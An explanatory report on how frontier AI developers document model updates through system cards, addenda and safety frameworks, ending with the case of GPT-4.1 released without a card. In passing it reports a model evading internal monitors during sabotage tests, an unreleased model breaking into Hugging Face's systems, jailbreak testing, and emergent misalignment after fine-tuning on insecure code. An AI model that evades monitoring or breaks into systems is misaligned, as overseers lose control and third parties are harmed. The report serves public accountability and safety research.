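# When frontier AI developers publish safety documentation for updated models

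## What is a system card, and what counts as a model update?

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about an AI system it has released. It describes what the system can do, how the developer tested its safety, and what safeguards it has. Companies that build frontier models, those at or near the most capable in existence, usually publish one with each major launch. A model card is a similar but usually shorter document, and Google calls all of its documents of this kind model cards.

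Developers keep changing models after release, sometimes within weeks. They retrain them, add slower but stronger modes, tighten or loosen filters, and sell smaller versions. After each change, the original system card may no longer describe the product accurately.

### Where the documents came from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the original model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were worried about bias because commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and the people affected found out only once the systems were in use. They proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record that broke down test results by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Their template had nine sections, and they illustrated it with cards for a smile detector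 and a toxic-comment filter. Each card was meant to describe a particular version of a model. In a "model version" field, the developer would state how that version differed from earlier ones, so that readers could match known bugs to the right model.

Documentation expanded from single models to whole systems a few years later. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces this change to Meta, which in 2022 published a prototype system card on how Instagram ranks its feed. A product like that combines many models with ranking rules and policy choices, so a description of any single model leaves out most of it.

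OpenAI brought the term to frontier language models in March 2023, when it appended a system card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI credits both earlier kinds of card and explains that it chose the word "system" because the analysis often covers use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. The card compares an early version that had few safety measures with the version OpenAI launched. OpenAI warned that the card was not comprehensive and excluded image input and custom fine-tuning, so it did not cover everything the company might later enable.

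It was also much longer than a two-page record, at 60 pages according to *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Other developers followed, though not always with the same name for the document. Anthropic published the *Claude 3 model card*, added an addendum for Claude 3.5, and then called its Claude 3.7 document a system card. Google still uses the older term, "model card", but Samadi points out that its model cards also include a good deal about safety testing and deployment.

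### What a card holds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is fairly typical of current system cards. Its summary of training gives little detail, mentioning diverse datasets, some filtering, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers.

The tests for dangerous capabilities matter more. Developers run them under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they do if they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to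 exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Misuse tests measure how the model responds to harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its training to refuse. OpenAI runs many of these tests with its production filters off, so the scores don't fully reflect the product people use. Alignment tests check for harmful behaviour that no user asked for, such as an agent exceeding its permissions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also describes the safeguards around the model and includes outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates models for deception. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* says such work is meant to check the company's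 safety claims and guard against blind spots.

A system card can include unfavorable findings. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to supervise by reading its written reasoning than its predecessor was, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage. An outsider would have had great trouble discovering this independently.

System cards are long. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words each.

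### Kinds of update

A model update is any change to what users get from a model already released. The most obvious way to move users to a newer model is to release it under a new number, as OpenAI did on 9 July 2026 with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers all three. But developers choose their own version numbers, so the number alone is weak evidence of how much changed.

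A developer can also release new weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, under an old name. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put newer versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the earlier ones in its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product. Two people using "GPT-5.6 Sol" at the same time could therefore have been using different models. OpenAI's document for the release, *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the versions "July" and "August". The August Sol had a regression, meaning a worse result on a safety test than the previous version. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its responses complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users and said it would keep monitoring.

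A new mode may use the same weights as an existing model but more computation for each answer, which can make the answers markedly better without retraining. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI launched on 5 March 2026 alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, appears to be such a mode. OpenAI described an earlier Pro mode, for GPT-5, as the ordinary thinking model in a setting that uses "parallel test-time compute", which means running several lines of reasoning at once.

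Some variants of a model are cheaper, and others are specialised for a field. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (September 2026) presents two cheaper relatives of Astra, trained with similar methods. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a variant specialised for the life sciences and includes tests of both virology troubleshooting and medicinal chemistry. The capabilities that make such a model useful to a biologist may also make it useful to someone planning harm.

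A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model itself. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber filters that blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and said in the system card that it would keep reducing the burden on harmless users. Each such adjustment changes what users can get from the same weights. A smaller kind of change is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic revises the prompt in its Claude apps from time to time and posts dated entries, as its *System prompts* explains, but it does not publish every version in use.

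Widening access to a model changes who can use it, and may change nothing else. Developers often begin with a limited release, open to selected users or labelled "preview", before offering the finished product to all customers, which is called general availability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company gave the three models first to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request. General release followed in July, with a new card. The argument for reassessing safety at that point is that safeguards adequate for a few vetted partners may not be adequate for the public.

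These kinds of update mix freely. The August release of GPT-5.6 combined new weights with a new default model for people on free accounts.

### What a developer can publish

The fullest response to a model update is a new system card, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November. A lighter one is an addendum, a short document that adds results for the updated model to an existing card and relies on that card for the rest. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how little an addendum can contain. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in distress, and on 27 October it published four sets of test results comparing the new version with the one from August. The share of acceptable answers on the new mental-health test rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, while the rate of factual errors on a separate quiz rose slightly,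 from 49% to 52%. OpenAI referred readers to the original card for more on how it studies such errors.

A developer can instead revise the card and keep a change log. OpenAI did this with the Astra card on three dates in September 2026. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, rewrote parts of the alignment section, and added appendices for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for "dots", a line of always-on agents. By the end of the month, the card covered products that OpenAI had not yet launched when it first published the card. Without a log, readers would have to compare copies to find the changes. ConductAtlas, a tracking service, reports such a comparison in *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026). On 14 July it found 251 altered sentences, including many changes of spacing and punctuation, and a new changelog section documenting an update of 10 July.

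A results page lets readers compare models' test scores, but it does not explain why the company judged a release acceptable. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 to show a subset of its test scores and promised to update it periodically, whereas system cards give scores at launch. The hub included GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without a system card.

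Some updates get only a passage in the launch post. The post for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has a section on alignment, although OpenAI also added the appendix to the Astra card. A developer can also publish nothing, leaving readers to guess whether an older card still applies.

A document's title is a poor guide to which of these it is. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed system cards, addenda and an "October 2026 update" together. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model named GPT-6.1 Terra and has sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, much like the October update for Sol and Luna.

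### Testing is not publishing

When a developer publishes nothing about an update, outsiders can't tell whether it tested the update thoroughly or skipped the tests because it thought the old results still held.

GPT-5.4 Pro shows how easily a failure to publish safety results can be confused with a failure to test. In March 2026, Parv Mahajan and a co-author published a post titled *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA, or state of the art, means the best available). They established only that OpenAI's card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking and that they could find no public safety results for Pro. They allowed that OpenAI might have tested Pro internally, but said they would bet "significant money" that any such testing was less comprehensive than the published work on Thinking. They may well be right, but that is a guess about what OpenAI did internally, whereas anyone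 can check whether it published results.

OpenAI had handled the same problem more openly with GPT-5. In passages that readers quoted under Mahajan's post, the company said it had not rerun most tests on the Pro mode because results for the ordinary thinking model were "strong proxies." It made an exception for biology, where the model was already near the High threshold and extra computation might push it over. Readers can dispute that judgement only because OpenAI disclosed it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had asked for the same openness about an earlier Pro mode that had no card of its own. If the company skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, he said, "they should just say that."

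Developers can also test a model after publishing its card. The mental-health test in the GPT-5 addendum did not exist when the August version launched, and OpenAI ran it on that version later. So a promptly published card can still lack the test that later matters most. Published scores can also become outdated. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-5.6 card that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards.

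### Who reads the documents

Mitchell and colleagues expected the card's readers to include software developers choosing a component, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people harmed by a model who might use the card to seek a remedy. According to Samadi, business customers still look to system cards for assurance, and journalists look to them for an account they can cite.

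Safety researchers use the scores to judge how close models have come to dangerous abilities. Mahajan argues that missing results for the strongest system give them a false picture of current risk, even when catastrophe is highly unlikely, as Mahajan grants it is for GPT-5.4 Pro. Others use system cards to grade developers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, draws on the Claude 4 system card for Anthropic's account of its training data. While GPT-5.6 was still in limited release, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called its card "the best hint" of what the model was like, and complained that OpenAI's cards omit much that Anthropic's contain.

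Few members of the public will read a 30,000-word system card. Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries that point to its full cards. Campsie and colleagues tried condensing system cards to the size of a Pokémon card, and found them difficult to compare directly because companies run different tests, or the same test under different settings.

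## Which updates have developers said they will document?

Developers have set triggers, meaning conditions that call for new tests or a new document, both in pledges they made to governments in 2023 and 2024 and in their own safety frameworks. Most of the detailed triggers concern testing. The promises to publish are shorter and vaguer, and few include a date.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

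On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". These reports, similar to system cards, were to include the safety tests the company had run, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

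Almost every word in that phrase could give a developer grounds not to document an update. The release has to be public, which arguably excludes a preview for selected customers. It also has to be new and significant, and the companies defined neither term. A retrained model under an old name could count as a new release or as a continuation of the existing one.

Where the commitments mention particular models, they also apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. It is unclear whether "current" refers to the frontier in 2023 or at the time of each release. If companies measure new models against the 2023 list, nearly every major release since 2024 is in scope, and so are many small, cheap models. If they measure against the best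 model available on launch day, a release counts only when it surpasses that model, and a company in second place could publish nothing for a year without breaking the commitments. The named models favour the first reading, but "current" could support either. Under both readings, a model that became much better at one dangerous task without improving at others might not be more powerful "overall".

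The companies set no deadline for the reports. They said the commitments would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California and the European Union have both passed laws since, so it is debatable how far the commitments still apply.

The second pledge came on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They endorsed the practice of publicly reporting what their models can and can't do, but did not specify which releases the reports would cover.

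The Seoul commitments in effect left each company to write its own triggers, and most of the leading companies did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, which was the first of its kind. xAI published its complete framework six months after the deadline, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

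### OpenAI: "covered" deployments and "major" ones

OpenAI already had a framework when it signed at Seoul. In a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 and promised a revised version later in 2025. The original framework called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods.

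OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, contains no such number in its general rule on what to test. The rule covers "any new or updated deployment" with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the corresponding risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that describes the protections against a dangerous capability and how well they work. An updated model might therefore be very capable and still fall outside the general rule if OpenAI had already addressed that level of danger in an earlier report.

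OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers. The first is every frontier model it plans to deploy externally. The second is any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including important systems that only staff use. The other two directly concern updates.

OpenAI has said it will document significant changes in the conditions under which it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, or adding major features. Such a change counts if it makes the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable", even if the model itself has not improved. This is the best-designed of OpenAI's rules for updates because it depends on whether the old analysis still holds.

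The remaining example is "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Taken literally, "unexpectedly" excludes an update that OpenAI knew would be much stronger, though OpenAI would presumably treat that as a new frontier model.

OpenAI runs its automated capability tests on every covered model before deployment, but whether an incremental update is covered depends on how much its capability has risen, which is what the tests measure. The scope rule includes no lighter check for deciding whether an update is covered. A footnote does set a default for models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one that stayed below the High threshold. These will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe capability has increased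 significantly. The default does not cover models derived from one above High, as OpenAI's flagship now is. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides.

All of this concerns testing. The results go to the same panel in a Capabilities Report, which is also internal. In a separate section, OpenAI promises to publish information about its results "for major deployments", a different term from the one it uses for testing. This information will include the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each tracked category and the reasons for deploying. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise details to protect safety or intellectual property.

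OpenAI does not define "major", set a deadline or promise that the information will take the form of a system card. It also does not say that major deployments are the same as covered ones. It could therefore decide that an update needed the full set of tests, run them, and publish nothing because the deployment wasn't major, without breaking its own policy.

OpenAI made a firmer commitment in the post announcing the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), than in the policy itself. It said it would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", which implies the same day or close to it. The post lists six earlier releases as precedents, including Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and the research tool deep research, so OpenAI was evidently counting more than brand-new models. The list does not include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had launched the day before.

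That 2025 version appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal duties, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

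In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update was finished. *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it Critical on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI confirmed that the rewrite was under way.

The replacement may require documentation at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper calls the most rigorous form an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI is still writing the rules. This documentation would inform a decision about training, and a company could keep it entirely internal.

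### Anthropic: from a capability test to a calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 31 March, had the most precise trigger of the three. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, and would run the full set of tests only if it was.

Anthropic used two proxies for "notably more capable", and either was enough. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, as judged by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, which Anthropic measured by time because it had no better way to estimate how much they added to capability. A model that met neither criterion needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of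 the policy, could order a full assessment at any time.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, which was not necessarily the last one it had released, so small increases added up across releases. If it released four updates after a full assessment, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the model before, no single step would reach a factor of four. But the fourth update would have about five times the baseline's effective compute (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1) and would need the full assessment. OpenAI's rule on "unexpectedly significant increases" names no baseline, so OpenAI could in principle release a series of small updates without any of them triggering the rule.

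Anthropic's original policy, of September 2023, set the interval at three months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company doubled this to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

Anthropic said that when it deployed a model, it would publish summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports, without the sensitive details. It produced a Capability Report after a comprehensive assessment, but not for an update that fell short of "notably more capable", so it was not obliged to publish a new summary for such an update.

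Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Its best-known change was to drop Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said part of the reasoning was that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding such a capability could force a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls because of this pressure. But any developer that judges for itself whether a trigger has been met faces similar pressure, and the more it stands to lose, the stronger the temptation to find that the model hasn't changed much. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments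 that a company won't follow in practice.

Anthropic replaced the old test with a schedule. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report gives an overall assessment of the dangers Anthropic's models pose and its defences against them. It must cover every model publicly available on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

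On paper, this is an improvement for routine updates, because an updated model has to be covered if people are using it, whether or not it is more capable. But the coverage could come late. If Anthropic releases an update the day after one report's coverage date, the next report could appear about seven months later, because the current report can take up to 30 days to come out and its successor up to six months after that. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, so a minor update may not get much space.

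Anthropic's schedule also covers changes in safeguards. If the company departs from the protections it described in a Risk Report, it must track and report any noteworthy change, generally in a later Risk Report. OpenAI's disclosure rule has no equivalent for safeguards that change after a launch.

In the months between Risk Reports, Anthropic must still publish an analysis of any model that it publicly deploys and judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (AI systems with wide access carrying out sabotage) and automated research and development. The list doesn't include cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks. The comparison can include models that Anthropic has analysed only in a system card, not in a Risk Report.

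Anthropic has not replaced the fourfold rule with another numerical threshold, and it makes the determination itself. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than those it has analysed before. For a model it sells to the public, Anthropic commits only to publish "when we publicly deploy". This most naturally means at launch, but the policy does not state that explicitly.

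None of this is a promise to publish a system card for each update. Anthropic says that Risk Reports, "unlike system cards", will not come out with each new model release. This describes system cards as something Anthropic publishes with new models, and readers may reasonably expect that to continue, but the sentence does not commit Anthropic to it or specify whether an updated model counts as "new". In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic also says that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for every release.

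### Google: one rule for tests, another for documents

Google also used numbers in its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A year later, in the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google instead said that it tests "at a regular cadence and on exceptional capability jumps".

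This rule lets Google release an update without repeating every test. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further protections, and Google sets an alert threshold well below each one. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled round of tests will reach the critical level, so an update released in between can rely on the earlier results. That assumption is sound only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, which is why an exceptional jump calls for tests outside the schedule. In explaining the rule, Google doesn't say how long the interval is or how large a jump would count as exceptional.

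The same card covers an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had tested the March version and found that it reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, but for none of the others. For the May version, Google repeated some of the cybersecurity tests and relied on the March results for everything else. On the main set of cyber challenges, the May version solved 13 of 28 medium tasks, compared with 11 for its predecessor, and both solved 4 of 12 hard ones. Google concluded that the May version had not reached the critical level. The card lists "N/A" for the May version under biological and other weapons, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment.

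That is a sensible way to save work if the smooth-growth assumption holds. Google also made clear which results belong to the May version and which come from March.

By early 2026 the framework also covered updates. Gallagher quotes a commitment to evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Either is enough, so an update could qualify by enabling a model to operate a computer, even if its scores on existing benchmarks stayed the same, or by making it much better at reasoning. "Material" also sounds like a lower bar than "exceptional". But the commitment is only to evaluate the model, so Google could meet it without showing anyone the results. That distinction mattered in the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

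Google said at the top of the 2025 card that it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", and that the next one would follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google also said that model cards "may be updated from time-to-time", for example to add new evaluations when it improves or revises a model.

Under this rule, a model gets its own technical report only if it belongs to a new family, regardless of any increase in capability or risk. Google decides where one family ends and the next begins, and the boundary can be unclear. For example, the card refers to "the 2.5 series" but introduces Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series".

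The timing clause matters more for users. Google publishes the report after general availability, so people can use a preview for months with only the model card to go on, and the clause sets no deadline for the report. Google says only that it "may" revise the card, so it could improve a model and leave the old card in place without breaking any rule it had stated there.

### The stated criteria side by side

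OpenAI once tied testing to a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic to a fourfold increase and Google to a sixfold increase. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their numbers with qualitative wording, and the later Google wording that Gallagher quotes has no number either. Outsiders could seldom have checked whether a model had crossed these thresholds, because they can't readily measure a company's effective compute. Anyone can check a publication date, so the gaps in the last column of this table are more serious than the loss of the numbers.

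| Developer and text | Trigger | Document promised | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House signatories, July 2023 | "New significant" public release of a model above the industry frontier | Public report on safety tests and limitations | None stated |
| Seoul signatories, May 2024 | None tied to a particular release | Safety framework; public reporting on capabilities and limitations | Framework by February 2025; none stated for reporting |
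| OpenAI, testing rule, April 2025 | New or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no Safeguards Report addresses | Capabilities Report (internal) | Before deployment |
| OpenAI, publication rule, April 2025 | "Major deployments" | Information on test results and the reasons for deploying | None stated |
| OpenAI, announcement, April 2025 | "Each frontier model release" | Preparedness findings | With the release |
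| Anthropic, spring 2025 | "Notably more capable": four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Capability Report (internal), with a public summary | Summary when the model is deployed |
| Anthropic, regular reports, July 2026 | The calendar; covers all publicly deployed models | Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic, public models between reports, July 2026 | "Significantly more capable" than all models already analysed in public | Analysis of the model's risks | "When we publicly deploy" |
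| Anthropic, internal models between reports, July 2026 | Misalignment or automated-research risks significantly above those already analysed in public | Analysis of the model's risks | Within 30 days of that finding |
| Google, testing rule, May 2025 | Regular interval, or an "exceptional" capability jump | None | Interval not stated |
| Google, testing rule quoted by Gallagher, early 2026 | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | None in the quoted rule | None in the quoted rule |
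| Google, technical reports, May 2025 | New model family | Technical report | After general availability; no deadline |
| Google, model cards, May 2025 | Improvement or revision of a model | Revised model card (optional) | "From time-to-time" |

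## Why did OpenAI release GPT-4.1 without a system card?

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the day before it published its revised Preparedness Framework. It sold the model and two smaller versions, mini and nano, only through its API, which developers use to build models into their own software. OpenAI did not publish a system card, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model".

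GPT-4.1 was still a large upgrade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the model solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. Each task provides a codebase and a description of a problem, and the model has to write a fix that runs and passes tests. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they wouldn't run on its systems. Counting those as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%. GPT-4.1 could also take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, and OpenAI recommended it for building agents.

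OpenAI was also steering customers towards GPT-4.1 from models that had system cards. Its launch post compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o throughout. It said it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from the API three months later, because GPT-4.1 was as good or better at "many key capabilities" and much cheaper. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* includes jailbreak tests, but developers who switched to GPT-4.1 as OpenAI advised had no system card for their new model. OpenAI could have written an addendum instead of a full card, as it had already done when it added image generation to the GPT-4o card.

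### The objections

Some of the criticism was mild. Manton Reece, a software developer and OpenAI customer, found the missing report "a little concerning". Reece (2025) didn't want to overreact, but thought system cards were worth having even if they "don't paint a perfect picture".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI's decision to drop a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. In remarks quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off". A similar complaint applies to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI gave its reason for omitting a system card to a journalist but left it out of the launch post, where customers would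 have seen it.

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify, its spokesperson pointed to two texts, including the rule in the revised Preparedness Framework that covers deployments with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold. This is a weak defence, because the rule determines what OpenAI tests and doesn't excuse it from publishing. The rule also wasn't public when GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first models launched under the new framework were o3 and o4-mini, two days after GPT-4.1, although CyberScoop calls GPT-4.1 the first model released since the change. The earlier framework, still the public one when GPT-4.1 launched, called for new tests when effective compute doubled, and OpenAI gave no compute figure for GPT-4.1 in its launch post.

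The other text, a 2023 blog post, contains the clause that limits the White House commitments to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier".

### What outsiders found

SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI products, published one of the first sets of safety results on 22 April, in *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025). Its researchers wrote instructions for a financial-advice chatbot, strengthened them against attack, and then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The scenarios covered 11 categories, including phishing, harmful content and off-topic chat.

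Given the same instructions, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-4o according to SplxAI's summary, and three times as often according to the body of its report. Editing the instructions to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 didn't help. Writing new instructions from scratch helped, but one of the researchers, Dominik Jurinčić, told CyberScoop that this took the team four to five hours.

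There are reasons to discount these numbers. SplxAI has a product to sell, keeps its full list of scenarios secret, and designed the original instructions for GPT-4o, which gave the older model an advantage. A financial chatbot that talks about motor racing also poses little danger. But a business that switched to GPT-4.1 would also have been using instructions it had written for the old model. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4.1 "can be more literal" and advised developers to be explicit, but it presented this as a prompting tip and didn't suggest that existing protections might weaken.

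In February 2025, a group including Owain Evans showed that training GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects, such as sympathy for Nazism. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk dated 23 April, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1. He described the results as "unpublished and hot off the press".

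Costa and Vicente later ran the same experiment on both models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They used OpenAI's API to fine-tune one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code as a control. They then asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 and GPT-4o, the model it was meant to replace, scored 93.2. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 scored 41.9 and GPT-4o scored 67.7, so GPT-4.1 fell about twice as far. Copies trained on secure code scored slightly higher than the originals. The test is small and relies on an AI judge, but the gap between the two models after training on insecure code is many times larger than the statistical error on either score.

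The two models showed no difference on these questions before fine-tuning, so a system card for GPT-4.1 would have revealed the problem only if OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on bad data and tested it again. Adler was worried about a similar kind of testing, which matters most for a model sold to developers, who can fine-tune it themselves.

Later in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse.

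Outside testing only partly replaces a developer's own report. Some results arrive months late, and testing depends on what the developer allows. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine AI providers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or that prohibited some competitive uses in ways that might discourage evaluators.

### ChatGPT and the Safety Evaluations Hub

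On 14 May 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4.1 available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for everyone, including free users. Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at OpenAI, said in a post quoted by VentureBeat that the company had planned to keep GPT-4.1 in the API, "but you all wanted it in chatgpt". OpenAI had built the model for developers, but it reached the general public within a month, still without a system card.

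Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller explanation on X that day. He said GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or new ways of interacting with a model, and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. He concluded that its safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model.

OpenAI also opened its Safety Evaluations Hub that day, with scores for GPT-4.1. Some of the scores were reassuring. GPT-4.1 avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time on the standard set of harmful requests and scored 0.86 on a harder set.

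The jailbreak results were mixed. StrongREJECT is an academic test that combines harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques. According to OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), the score measures how safe the model is against the most effective 10% of techniques for each request. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 out of 1. Someone who tried several published techniques would therefore have had a good chance of finding one that worked, though the score doesn't mean that 77% of all jailbreaks worked, because it counts only the strongest attacks.

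GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by human testers. VentureBeat took this as a sign of "more robust real-world safety under typical use". That seems fair for typical users, but a determined attacker can look up published jailbreak techniques.

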